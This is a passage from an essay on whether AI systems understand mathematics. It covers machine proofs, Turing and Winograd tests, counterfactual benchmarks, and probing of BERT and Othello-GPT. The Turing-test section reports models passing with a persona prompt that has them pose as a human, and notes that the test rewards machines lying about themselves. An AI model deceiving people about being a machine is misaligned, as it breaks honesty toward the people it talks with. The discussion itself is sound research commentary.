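The classification suggests that this contrast is less sharp than it sounds. If no one person can absorb a proof, a community might still understand it by dividing it up. Six hundred mathematicians could read 100 pages each of the Riemann proof. Whether they would then understand the theorem depends on how the parts fit together. A summary of the parts could explain the whole proof if each part establishes a result that can be used in the others without its details, but not if the proof consists of thousands of unrelated calculations.

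Nguyen also compares the loss of mathematical skill to the loss of skill at navigation, which nobody mourns now that we have satellite positioning. The comparison suits people who only use theorems, such as an engineer who needs to know whether a method works. But a navigator mainly wants the position, so the comparison doesn't suit mathematicians who want to know why a theorem is true.

In another reply on the same page, the researcher M. Levent Doğan accepts that understanding matters more than results but finds it odd to blame machines for producing results when universities have long judged mathematicians by their lists of publications. This is a fair criticism of universities, but it supports the medallists' view that counting results is a poor measure of understanding.

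### Gowers's test and Sarnak's test

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who didn't sign the declaration, had surveyed the machines' successes in August. Gamburd reports that Gowers thought most of them were counterexamples, which the machines found by drawing on wide knowledge and trying many unlikely approaches. For evidence that machines can do more than this, Gowers proposed looking for proofs whose methods are new and surprising but "with hindsight come to seem beautiful and natural".

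This test mainly shows whether people can gain understanding from a machine's proof. The result takes time, because a method may seem natural only in hindsight, and by then people may have done much of the work. If mathematicians spend ten years turning a machine's proof of the Riemann hypothesis into a beautiful book, the beauty may come from their work rather than the machine's. We would learn more about the machine if the method seemed natural as soon as someone described it, and more still if the machine could explain why it had tried that method.

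Peter Sarnak, a number theorist, proposed a different test in 2025. He named it after AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. The machine would have no access to existing mathematical theory, and the examiners would ask it whether the Ramanujan conjecture is true. To state the conjecture, one multiplies out the infinite product

x(1 − x)²⁴(1 − x²)²⁴(1 − x³)²⁴…

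and writes τ(n) for the number in front of xⁿ. The conjecture says that for every prime p,

|τ(p)| ≤ 2p^(11/2)

For p = 2, τ(2) is −24 and the limit is about 90.5, so the claim holds. A computer can check one prime after another this way, but it will never finish. Pierre Deligne, one of the declaration's signatories, proved the conjecture in the 1970s using a large body of abstract theory. Sarnak predicts that a machine without such theory will fail, because mathematicians need theories to find such proofs and to explain them to one another.

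Neither of the famous proofs of 2026 meets Sarnak's conditions. OpenAI's agents could consult a stored copy of the internet, and Claude had learned from human number theory. Gamburd compares the Navier–Stokes proof to the work of Stockfish, a chess program that extended human chess theory. He thinks the proof drew on published work by the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and on Alpöge and Buckmaster's work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw Alpöge and Buckmaster's work before its release, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the two mathematicians' use of its products helped improve its models.

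Failing Sarnak's test would not show that a machine lacks understanding. A person who had never learned any mathematics would fail it too, and even Ramanujan learned from books. Passing would be impressive but might not help people at all. As Sarnak points out, we would know that important statements were true without understanding why, just as AlphaZero never explained its moves in terms people could follow. The test is most useful for distinguishing a machine that invents theories from one that applies ours, and most mathematicians mostly apply theories that others invented.

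### Measuring the layout of proofs

There are enough machine-made proofs in Lean to compare them statistically with human ones. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) randomly sampled 96 of the 524 projects in OpenAI's public library of AI-written mathematics. Aryal compared them mainly with mathlib, which hundreds of people wrote and reviewed, and on a smaller scale with two human research projects.

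Aryal looked at intermediate claims, which mathematicians call lemmas when they are important enough to name. Suppose we know that a ≤ b and b ≤ c, and want to prove that a ≤ c + 1. We might first establish that a ≤ c and then use that claim once. Stating the claim separately may help a reader, but it makes the formal proof slightly longer. An intermediate claim saves space only if the proof uses it several times. If proving the claim takes s steps and the proof uses it u times, it is worth stating when

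(u − 1) × s > u + 1

If the proof uses a ten-step claim three times, the left side is 20 and the right side is 4, so the claim is well worth stating once. If the proof uses it only once, the left side is 0.

Aryal calculated how long each proof would be without intermediate claims. A program then searched each expanded proof for repeated pieces of argument worth stating once and reusing. The available compression is how much reusing these pieces would shorten the expanded proof, and the realised share is the fraction of that saving achieved by the author's own intermediate claims.

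| | mathlib | Human research projects | OpenAI's library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs that are longer with their intermediate claims than without | 13% | 26% | 40% |
| Share of available compression realised | 73% | 61% | 31% |
| The same share, in proofs that use no automation | 86% | 82% | 55% |

"Automation" here means commands that make Lean work out a stretch of routine steps. These stretches are often long and repetitive, and no author could tidy them up, so the last row gives a fairer comparison, with a gap of 31 percentage points instead of 42. Automation also explains most of the extra length of OpenAI's proofs. Once Aryal set it aside, choosing the best of the intermediate claims already in the proofs would shorten those in OpenAI's library no more than it would shorten those in mathlib. OpenAI's proofs still state many claims that don't make them shorter, and they contain unnamed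 repetitions that are worth naming.

Wilkenfeld's idea that understanding is compression refers to the compact representation that a person has in mind. Someone with a very short plan could still write out a long, repetitive proof, so under this idea, long, repetitive machine proofs don't show that the machines understand less than people do.

A repetitive proof doesn't necessarily mean that its author lacks understanding. One proof in mathlib, that the determinant of an eight-by-eight matrix is 1, has 561,653 steps when written without intermediate claims. Naming the repeated pieces would reduce it to 21,052 steps, but the human author's layout saves none. An automatic command wrote the same pieces again and again, so the repetition is no reason to think the author doesn't understand determinants.

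The comparison with people also has limits. Mathlib's reviewers shorten and polish proofs before accepting them, and the unpolished human sample has only 11 projects, from two efforts. The method counts a repetition only if two pieces are identical, so it misses the most useful kind of lemma, a general statement that the author applies to different cases. The savings are also modest, since even the best choice among the authors' own claims would halve at most 2.3% of the proofs in any collection. Aryal says that the figures describe the derivations and don't measure their mathematical worth.

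### Proving Euclid again

In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had language models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* in ordinary language. Claude Opus 4.6 went through the book three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. For each proposition, the model could cite only Euclid's definitions, his basic assumptions and earlier propositions. Li and colleagues then compared the models' citations with those in a standard English translation of Euclid.

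They measured overlap by dividing the number of items that both proofs cite by the number that at least one of them cites:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If one proof cites items 1, 2 and 3 and another cites 2, 3 and 4, the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. The overlap averaged about 0.68 between the three Opus runs, but about 0.37 between those runs and the human text. Definitions and basic assumptions made up about 40% of Opus's citations, compared with 13% in the human text. Li and colleagues call this style "building from the ground up".

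The clearest example is Euclid's proposition that if a is to b as c is to d, then a + b is to b as c + d is to d. The human proof assumes the proposition is false and derives a contradiction using three earlier propositions. The AI proof checks directly that the new ratios satisfy the definition of equal ratios. The two proofs have no citations in common.

Part of the difference probably arises because the models had to list everything they used, whereas Euclid's text leaves many definitions and assumptions unmentioned. About 68% of Opus's proofs followed the same route as the human proof and differed only in how detailed the citations were. The route was different in about 27% of Opus's proofs, 35% of GPT-6 Astra's and only 7% of Fable's. But even when Li and colleagues counted only citations of earlier propositions, the models cited ones from further back than Euclid did. Telling GPT-6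 Astra to prefer well-established propositions made almost no difference.

Mathematicians establish propositions partly so that nobody has to think through the details again, and a model that returns to the definitions makes less use of those propositions. Li and colleagues suggest that this may make AI proofs harder to read, but they did not test any readers. In the example about ratios, some students might well learn more from the direct proof, because it shows what equal ratios are. Researchers could test whether a style helps people understand by giving mathematicians both versions and asking them which assumptions the theorem needs, or whether it extends to a new case. Counts of citations and repeated steps can at most suggest which proofs to use in such a test.

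### Whether the machines understood

We can learn even less about the machine from such counts. A stable style is good evidence that a model has a method and isn't choosing its citations at random, but both Euclid's critics and his admirers could have one. Clumsy proofs are weak evidence against understanding, because a model learns to write what its training rewards. Gamburd notes that the most important reward in training on formal proofs is the checker's verdict, and a checker accepts ugly proofs as well as elegant ones.

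We can learn more from how the machines found their proofs. On Hills's account, someone who understands why a result holds can apply similar reasons to a similar case. OpenAI's agents did something like this when they were given the solution for fluids without viscosity and then solved the harder problem with viscosity. Bastounis and colleagues report a smaller example, in which they asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies between one lemma in the paper and the Lean code. In under four minutes it found that the code needed an extra derivative and traced this to the different series in the two arguments. They had told it which lemma to examine, but it still had to work out why the two versions differed.

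If understanding is a set of abilities, these are fairly good reasons to credit the machines with some understanding of mathematics. It is less clear what had this understanding. Chen and colleagues' advice to specify the system is useful here, because perhaps no single agent grasped the whole Navier–Stokes argument, and people helped by passing ideas between groups. In the Riemann case, the system might be Claude together with Alpöge. If understanding must be conscious, neither proof gives evidence of it.

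The proofs are weaker evidence than one might expect that logical competence is sufficient for intelligence. Lean checked the steps, but language models chose them, having learned how from mathematics that people wrote.

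## Tests of behaviour

Language models learned their mathematics from text that people wrote, so a correct answer might come from understanding the subject or from imitating similar text. Researchers try to tell which by altering the problem. Suppose a model correctly says that if Ann has three apples and eats one, she has two left. If we rename her Priya, the answer should stay the same, because the name doesn't affect the sum. If we change "eats" to "buys", the answer should become four. A model that relies on the wording may get the renamed problem wrong, or may still answer "two" when the verb changes because the rest of the problem is so similar.

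### Descartes's two tests

In 1637 René Descartes proposed two ways to tell a machine from a person. The first was to test its use of language. He could imagine a machine that spoke some words, but not one that could give "an appropriately meaningful answer to whatever is said in its presence" (in the translation that Millière and Buckner quote), which he thought even the dullest people could do. The second was to observe its actions across many tasks. A machine might do some things better than people, but he thought it would fail at others, and that these failures would reveal that it didn't act from understanding. In his view, reason works on every kind of problem, whereas a machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each.

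Today's language models give sensible answers on almost any subject, so they pass Descartes's language test as he worded it. Either they understand, or he was wrong to think that only understanding could produce such answers. Further conversation with them won't settle which. His test of action is harder to apply, because people are also good at some things and bad at others.

### The Turing test

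In the original version of Turing's imitation game (1950), a man pretends to be a woman while an interrogator exchanges typed messages with him and a real woman. Turing proposed putting a machine in the man's place and asking whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing also predicted that, in about the year 2000, interrogators would identify the machine correctly no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. He did not offer this as a criterion for passing, though people often treat it as one.

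Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen released a controlled study of the Turing test in 2025, and a journal published it in 2026. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time, then judged which was the person. Some language models received only a short explanation of the game, while others received a "persona" prompt. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, describes this prompt as instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and slang. The table combines Dolan's figures with those in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

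| System | Length of chat | How often interrogators took it for the person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
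| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% |

GPT-4.5 with a persona clearly passed the Turing test. But the persona prompt roughly doubled its score without teaching it anything about the world, so the score can't measure how much the model understands. ELIZA, which mostly turned people's remarks back into questions, scored about as well as GPT-4o but probably didn't understand as much. Most interrogators made small talk about daily life, opinions and feelings, and tended to take typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of a person. Bergen concluded that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

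Turing let the interrogator ask anything, so in principle his test could include every variation that researchers have since tried, but in practice how searching it is depends on the interrogator. An interrogator may fail because the machine's answers really are indistinguishable from people's, or because the interrogator misses the differences. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) separated these two explanations in *Beyond pass or fail*. They showed more than 3,800 people pairs of answers, one by a person and one by a model, to questions about short stories involving irony, deception or misunderstanding. They measured skill by d′, which is 0 for guessing and higher for better discrimination. When people had to pick out the machine's answer, their d′ was 1.36 against GPT-4 and 0.77 against GPT-5.

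Yet a simple statistical model, using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation, identified the source of GPT-5's answers 92.5% of the time, and GPT-5 reached a d′ of about 2 as an interrogator. People had therefore missed detectable differences. Most of these differences had little to do with understanding the stories, so a better interrogator would not have made this a better test of understanding.

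*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model also passed in a small Finnish experiment from May 2026, which 36 people completed. This suggests that the result isn't limited to English.

Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, thinks there are only various tests like Turing's, with different judges, so it is a mistake to ask whether models have passed "the" Turing test. A "credulous" judge has an ordinary chat and notices nothing odd, while an "incredulous" judge is an expert who probes for abilities that intelligence is supposed to involve. Language models have satisfied many credulous judges but have not generally satisfied incredulous ones. Rapaport compares the test to a television cooking contest, where the winner depends partly on the judges' tastes. He argues that Turing was right to ask whether we take a machine to be intelligent instead of what intelligence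 really is.

This is a good account of what the test measures, but accepting it means giving up on using the test to learn about the machine. In Rapaport's own example, someone pretending to be Hamlet chatted with ELIZA, which happened to repeat an earlier remark at a point where the repetition suggested a new idea about the play. The user was impressed, but Rapaport says that we learn more about the user from this than about ELIZA.

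Turing also mentioned an oral examination, which he said people use to find out whether someone really understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks the author of a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the author replies that it wouldn't scan. This is much closer to a test of understanding than small talk is, because the examiner changes a detail that matters and asks what follows.

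### Winograd schemas

Hector Levesque, who had argued that sufficiently varied behaviour is strong evidence of a general method, disliked the Turing test because it rewards deception. To pass, a machine must lie when asked how tall it is. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) proposed a test with clear right answers. In a typical item, the machine reads that a trophy "doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", and has to say which of the two is too big. In the other version, "small" replaces "big".

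A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by one word, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. A machine sees only one sentence from each pair and chooses between two answers, so guessing gets about half of them right. A rule based only on word order can't do better, because the order is the same in both sentences.

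The designers also tried to exclude items that a machine could solve by word association. They rejected "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together, and replaced the racecar with a delivery truck. They thought it very unlikely that statistics could solve the harder items. Their strongest claim was that anything that answered a series of these questions correctly would almost certainly be thinking in the full sense.

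*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that no system did much better than chance in a 2016 competition, but that one scored 72.5% in May 2019 and another 90.1% that November. Systems soon did well on a larger set of about 44,000 sentences too. Current models score too high for the test to reveal much about them.

Two of the three designers were among those who wrote about its defeat, and they no longer thought that passing showed common sense. They gave several reasons:

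- They had assumed that because people use background knowledge to interpret the pronoun, a machine would have to do the same.
- It was hard to tell whether an item was free of statistical clues.
- The items covered only some areas of common sense, and hardly any concerned what one person believes about another's beliefs.
- They hadn't asked for explanations, because they had no clear way to mark them.

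Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that clever engineers would solve the schemas without solving the problem of understanding, so the objection wasn't invented after the machines succeeded. The defeat shows that nobody had found out beforehand how well a machine without common sense could do on the schemas, but it doesn't show that these machines lacked common sense.

### Counting in eights

Another approach is to keep the method a problem requires and change a familiar assumption. In ordinary arithmetic we carry when a column reaches ten. In base eight we carry when it reaches eight, and the digits 8 and 9 don't exist. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) includes the sum 14 + 57 in base eight:

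- 4 and 7 make eleven, which is one eight and three, so write 3 and carry 1;
- 1, 5 and the carried 1 make 7, so write 7.

The answer is 73. A model that falls back on ordinary arithmetic says 71.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) made this kind of test well known. It gave language models two-digit additions in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16, and separately checked whether they knew what number comes next in each base. GPT-4 was almost perfect in base ten and much less accurate in less common bases, although it usually passed the check. That result is also out of date. The obvious explanation for it was that models had seen far more sums in base ten, but it is less clear whether it showed a lack of competence. People who have only used base ten may also make mistakes in base nine, but most who can carry in base ten can learn to do so in base nine if they have paper and time.

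Newer tests have kept the idea and made it harder. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) changes facts in a database but keeps the questions the same, so that a model has to answer from the table rather than from memory. GPT-5.4-Mini lost no accuracy on simple lookups, about 10 percentage points on questions that required combining tables, and about 19 on the most complex questions. The model can evidently follow an unfamiliar table, but remembered facts interfere as the questions become harder.

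*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of "what if" question about a computer program. Suppose a program doubles its input and adds a hidden number. If we tell a model that the hidden number is 4 and ask for the output for an input of 5, it only has to calculate 14. If we instead say that an input of 3 produced 10, and ask what an input of 5 would have produced, the model must first infer that the hidden number was 4. Reasoning models of 2025 such as o4-mini were nearly perfect on the first kind of question but got less than half of the second kind right.

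Models also have trouble with open-ended hypothetical questions. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six models in August on long chains of consequences. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but all six were far from perfect, and all did better on scientific and technical scenarios than on others. More capable models have appeared since, so these scores understate what the best systems can do. Such scenarios rarely have a single right answer, so the scores are harder to interpret than scores on sums in base eight.

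### Changed numbers and irrelevant clauses

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 school arithmetic problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also made a set of problems with an extra clause irrelevant to the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

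Changing names and numbers made little difference to the best models of the time, though weaker ones lost several points. Adding irrelevant clauses lowered scores much more. GPT-4o fell from about 95% to 63%, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview fell from about 93% to 77%, and one small model fell by 65 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were copying steps they had seen in training rather than really reasoning.

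Critics replied that many of the smaller drops were within the range of chance, and that some of the new numbers made the sums harder. The irrelevant clauses are better evidence, but they break the convention that every number in a school problem is there for a reason. A model that subtracts the small kiwis may have misjudged which kiwis it was meant to count, which would still be a mistake, but of interpretation rather than arithmetic. The figures also describe older models that couldn't have produced the proofs of 2026, and o1-preview's smaller loss of accuracy suggested even then that reasoning traces helped.

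### *The Illusion of Thinking*

Another group at Apple, including some of the same researchers, varied the size of a problem while keeping its rules fixed. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves and ten take 1,023.

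The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that point they also wrote shorter reasoning traces, although they had room for longer ones. Giving them the method for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the five-disk tower but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues thought the model might have seen few examples of that puzzle in training.

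Within days, Alex Lawsen published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written with Claude and partly as a joke. It made two serious points:

- The models had to print every move, and the largest towers needed more text than they could produce. If a move takes about ten tokens, 15 disks need over 300,000. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves instead, the models could write one.
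- Some of the river crossings had no solution. With six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, nobody can get everyone across under the rules, yet the scoring counted the models as failing.

Models can't be faulted for failing puzzles that have no solution. Output length explains less, because a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi needs only about 10,000 tokens and models failed there too. Many textbooks also include a program for the Tower of Hanoi, so writing one may take only memory. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a replication from later in 2025, found that models still had trouble at around eight disks when they worked through the puzzle a few moves at a time, but that they solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs as long as a solution existed.

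Even where the text fits, a sudden collapse needn't mean that a model lacks the method. Suppose it knows exactly what to do but makes a slip in one move out of every thousand. Its chance of a perfect solution is

0.999^(2ⁿ − 1)

A solver that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete the Tower of Hanoi without an error about 88% of the time with seven disks, 36% with ten, and almost never with fifteen. A person who recited the moves without touching any disks would probably do worse. But occasional slips can't explain the failure on the 11-move river crossing or the shorter reasoning traces.

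By 2026, length alone was no longer an obstacle, as GPT-6 Astra's very long Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof shows. The model could use Lean to find and correct its mistakes, whereas the models Apple tested had no checker. The comparison is therefore unfair as a test of one unaided model, but people also manage long calculations by checking their work.

### Potemkin understanding

A student who can define a concept usually understands it well enough to recognise examples. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) tested whether this holds for machines. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme, though it recognised the mismatch when asked about the word.

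They explained why this matters with a short piece of mathematics. Let f\* be the correct interpretation of a concept, and let H be the set of all the ways in which people interpret it, rightly or wrongly. A set of questions S is a good exam for people if

f ∈ H and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, together imply f = f\*

A person who answers all the exam questions correctly understands the concept. But this rule covers only the ways people interpret a concept. If a machine can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person does, it may pass the exam and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

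"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time. For the concepts they had defined correctly, their "potemkin rate", an error rate adjusted for guessing, was 55% for recognising examples and 40% each for producing and editing them. Guessing gets half of the recognition questions right, so the measure doubles the error rate on that task, and the models got about 27 questions in 100 wrong.

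That is still a lot of mistakes for someone who knows the definition, but people make such mistakes too, as when statistics students define a p-value correctly and then misread one, which happens often. Rhyme is also an awkward example because it depends on sound, which a model trained on text has no access to. The seven models date from early 2025 or before, so their error rates are weak evidence about the models of 2026. The argument about exams is less dated because it applies to any test that people designed for one another.

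When Zhao and colleagues used GPT-5 as an interrogator, it was better than people at telling human answers from its own, but its explanations only partly matched the features that predicted its choices. People were better at saying what had guided them. Being better at a task therefore doesn't always mean being better at describing how one does it, which is a reason to be careful with the proposal to ask machines for explanations.

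### The ARC puzzles

François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, designed the ARC puzzles in 2019 so that practice on old ones would be little help with new ones. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that connects them and apply it to a new grid. A very easy one might look like this, with R for red and B for blue:

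```
before      after
. . R       . . .
. B .       . . .
. . .       . B R
```

The rule is that coloured squares fall to the bottom. Real puzzles combine several ideas of this sort.

For five years language models did badly on the ARC tests. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing time. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, released a harder version in March 2025, on which the leading models at first scored only a few per cent. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on this second version. A third version, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, in which the player has to discover both the goal and the rules. People could solve all of the games, while the best models scored below 1% at launch. Scores on both earlier versions eventually rose sharply, so the launch score is a poor guide to how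 models will perform by December.

Success on ARC is evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense only if the system learned the rule efficiently. OpenAI trained o3 on many of the public puzzles, and the model's best score took a very large amount of computation per puzzle. A system may also produce the correct grid using the wrong rule. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Beger, Mitchell and colleagues asked for the rule as well as the grid. The best models matched people's accuracy on simple puzzles presented as text, but they stated rules based on accidental features of the examples more often than people did.

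### When a failure counts

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) distinguishes failure at a task from success that disappears after a small change. Unstable success is more interesting because it suggests that the model got the original answer for the wrong reason. But a system with the underlying competence could still show either pattern because of errors in performance.

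Researchers can check whether a suspected obstacle caused a failure by removing it and testing again. Stating that people can see through the transparent bag removed many of the models' mistakes. If the mistakes had continued, a failure to work this out could not have explained them. Likewise, a limit on length cannot explain why models still failed on eight disks when they had plenty of room for the answer. If a defender attributes every failure to performance without saying what change would prevent it, the claim cannot be tested.

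Errors are also more informative when they follow a pattern. A model that answers 71 to the sum in base eight has added in base ten, whereas random errors may just be slips. With the altered tables, the model made no errors on simple lookups but made more as the reasoning got longer. This pattern fits a model that has the ability but applies it inconsistently better than one that lacks it altogether. The difference may not matter much to someone who wants to rely on the model. Logical competence has to be reliable, and a model that reverts to familiar facts doesn't fully have it.

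### Whether people fail too

People fail many of the same variations. In a French study from around 1980, researchers told schoolchildren that there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship and asked how old the captain was. Most of the children added the numbers and answered 36. Song and colleagues list other weaknesses that people and models share, including a tendency to be swayed by the first figure they see or by the wording of a question. Both also show content effects in logic.

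So a failure of this kind can't show that models understand nothing, unless it shows the same about the children. But models also make errors that people rarely make. Adults rarely misread the trophy sentence, and few people who can explain an ABAB rhyme scheme would offer a word that they know doesn't rhyme. Song and colleagues also report that earlier information interferes with a model's recall of later updates much more than with a person's. Such errors are better evidence that models work differently from people, though models may still understand in a different way.

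### What success adds

How much a success should persuade us depends on how likely the machine was to succeed without understanding. Bayes's rule makes this exact:

odds of understanding afterwards = odds beforehand × P(pass, if it understands) / P(pass, if it doesn't)

Suppose a machine that understands would pass a test 95% of the time. If a machine that relied on shortcuts would pass only 5% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that a machine understands by 19. If the machine using shortcuts would pass 90% of the time, a pass multiplies those odds by only about 1.06. The designers of the Winograd schemas believed their test was like the first case, but it turned out to be much closer to the second.

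Each well-chosen variation therefore removes a particular reason for doubt. New numbers rule out memorised answers, and an unusual base rules out a habit tied to base ten. No list of variations rules out every shortcut, because machines might go wrong in ways people don't, and nobody can list them all. Researchers can do better when they also control what the machine is trained on. Millière and Buckner describe models trained only on text in which every verb stood next to its subject. These models still made verbs agree with their subjects in new sentences where many words separated the two, so they can't have copied the agreement from examples.

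A system that succeeds on enough variations of a task very likely uses a general method, as Levesque argued about addition. Whether using such a method counts as understanding depends on the account of understanding one accepts. If understanding is a set of abilities, a system that passes every relevant variation has it, at least for the subject tested. If understanding requires an internal model or the right causal history, passing is only evidence of it. Chen and colleagues sensibly advise narrowing the claim to fit the test. Adding correctly in every base would then show that a model understands addition, but not that it understands numbers in general.

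A follower of Searle will not accept these tests as evidence of understanding. The Chinese room passes every test by stipulation, and Searle says it understands nothing. On his view, a program without understanding could be just as likely to pass as a person who understands. The likelihood ratio in Bayes's rule would then be 1, and passing would not change the odds that the program understands. Levesque and colleagues answer with Levesque's earlier argument that the universe is too small to hold the necessary lookup table, but that counts only against lookup tables like Block's, and the man in the room could be following a compact program with a general method. Searle's followers are therefore consistent, but they must give the same verdict on a machine that fails all of these tests and a machine that passes them all.

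## Tests that look inside the machine

If intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers, as Block thought, then even a perfect test score does not settle whether the system is intelligent. Neural networks are unusually easy to investigate because researchers can record every number a network computes, change some of them and run the same input again, which nobody can do with a brain. The hard part is working out how these numbers relate to what the text is about.

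### Singular or plural

In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", the verb has to agree with "author", although "teachers" is closer to it. BERT is a language model from 2018 that fills in missing words. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (Hao and Linzen, 2023) investigates how BERT predicts "is" or "are" in such sentences.

At each layer, BERT represents each word by a vector of 768 numbers. To find out whether these vectors carry information about the subject's number, researchers train a probe, a small separate program that sees only the vectors and has to answer "singular" or "plural". The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

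w · x + b

where x is the vector, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. It answers "singular" if the result is positive and "plural" if it is negative. If it is usually right about new sentences, the vectors carry the information. Millière and Buckner call this the information condition on representation.

BERT might carry the information without using it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) illustrates this with a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the city's streets, but someone who could use it only to soak up spilled milk wouldn't be using that information. So there is also a use condition, which requires that the information guide what the system does. To test this, researchers change the information and see whether the system's behaviour changes to match.

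Hao and Linzen used probes to find a few directions, b₁ to bₖ, along which vectors for singular and plural subjects differ. If λ₁ to λₖ measure how far a vector h lies along each direction, the altered vector is

h′ = h − α(λ₁b₁ + … + λₖbₖ)

Suppose there is only one direction, and a singular subject lies at +3 along it. Setting α to 1 moves it to 0, which erases the information, while setting α to 2 moves it to −3, where a plural subject would be. Erasing the information should lower BERT's accuracy on verbs to chance, about half right, and reversing it should make nearly every verb wrong.

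BERT chose the right verb 91.7% of the time before the change and the wrong one 84.6% of the time after it. These results used α = 5, which pushes vectors well past where they normally lie, but smaller values had the same kind of effect. The change did no general damage. When Hao and Linzen applied it to words other than nouns and verbs, BERT predicted those words as well as before. Changes along random directions made those predictions far worse.

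Hao and Linzen used labelled sentences only for their probes, so Titus's objection to an earlier experiment on BERT doesn't apply here. The model must have learned to track number from ordinary text. But number is largely a matter of grammar, and Titus wanted evidence about meaning.

### When a state is wrong

A representation can also be mistaken. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes a test for this. Suppose a model writes "are" after a singular subject, and the probe classifies the model's vector as plural. Researchers then move the vector towards "singular" without changing anything else in it. If the model now writes "is", it probably made the mistake because it had represented the subject as plural. If the vector had carried no information about number, the model would have lacked a representation rather than had a mistaken one.

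This test assumes the state is supposed to track something. Millière and Buckner illustrate the difficulty with a frog. Flies usually trigger a certain state in its brain, but bees sometimes do too. If the state is about whatever triggers it, it is about flies-or-bees, and the frog is never wrong. Most theorists therefore add that the state has a function. It is about flies if natural selection kept it because it helped frogs catch flies, so when a bee triggers it, the frog is wrong. For a neural network, training takes the place of natural selection.

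*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* objects that a system with a mind of its own must be able to be wrong "by its own lights", and that by that standard a language model is only predicting tokens, which it does well. There is a good reply for grammatical number. A model that takes a singular subject for a plural one will tend to predict the wrong verb form, and training corrects it, so the standard doesn't come only from the researcher. The objection is harder to answer for facts about the world, since pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, whether or not it is true. Millière and Buckner report a proposal that posttraining fills this gap by rewarding accurate answers. That seems plausible, although posttraining rewards answers that people judge to be accurate.

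### A board learned from lists of moves

The best-known search for a representation of something outside language used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can alter much of the board, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

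Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. It saw only lists of squares, such as E3, D3, C5, and nobody told it the rules or that there was a board. In new games, its preferred next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

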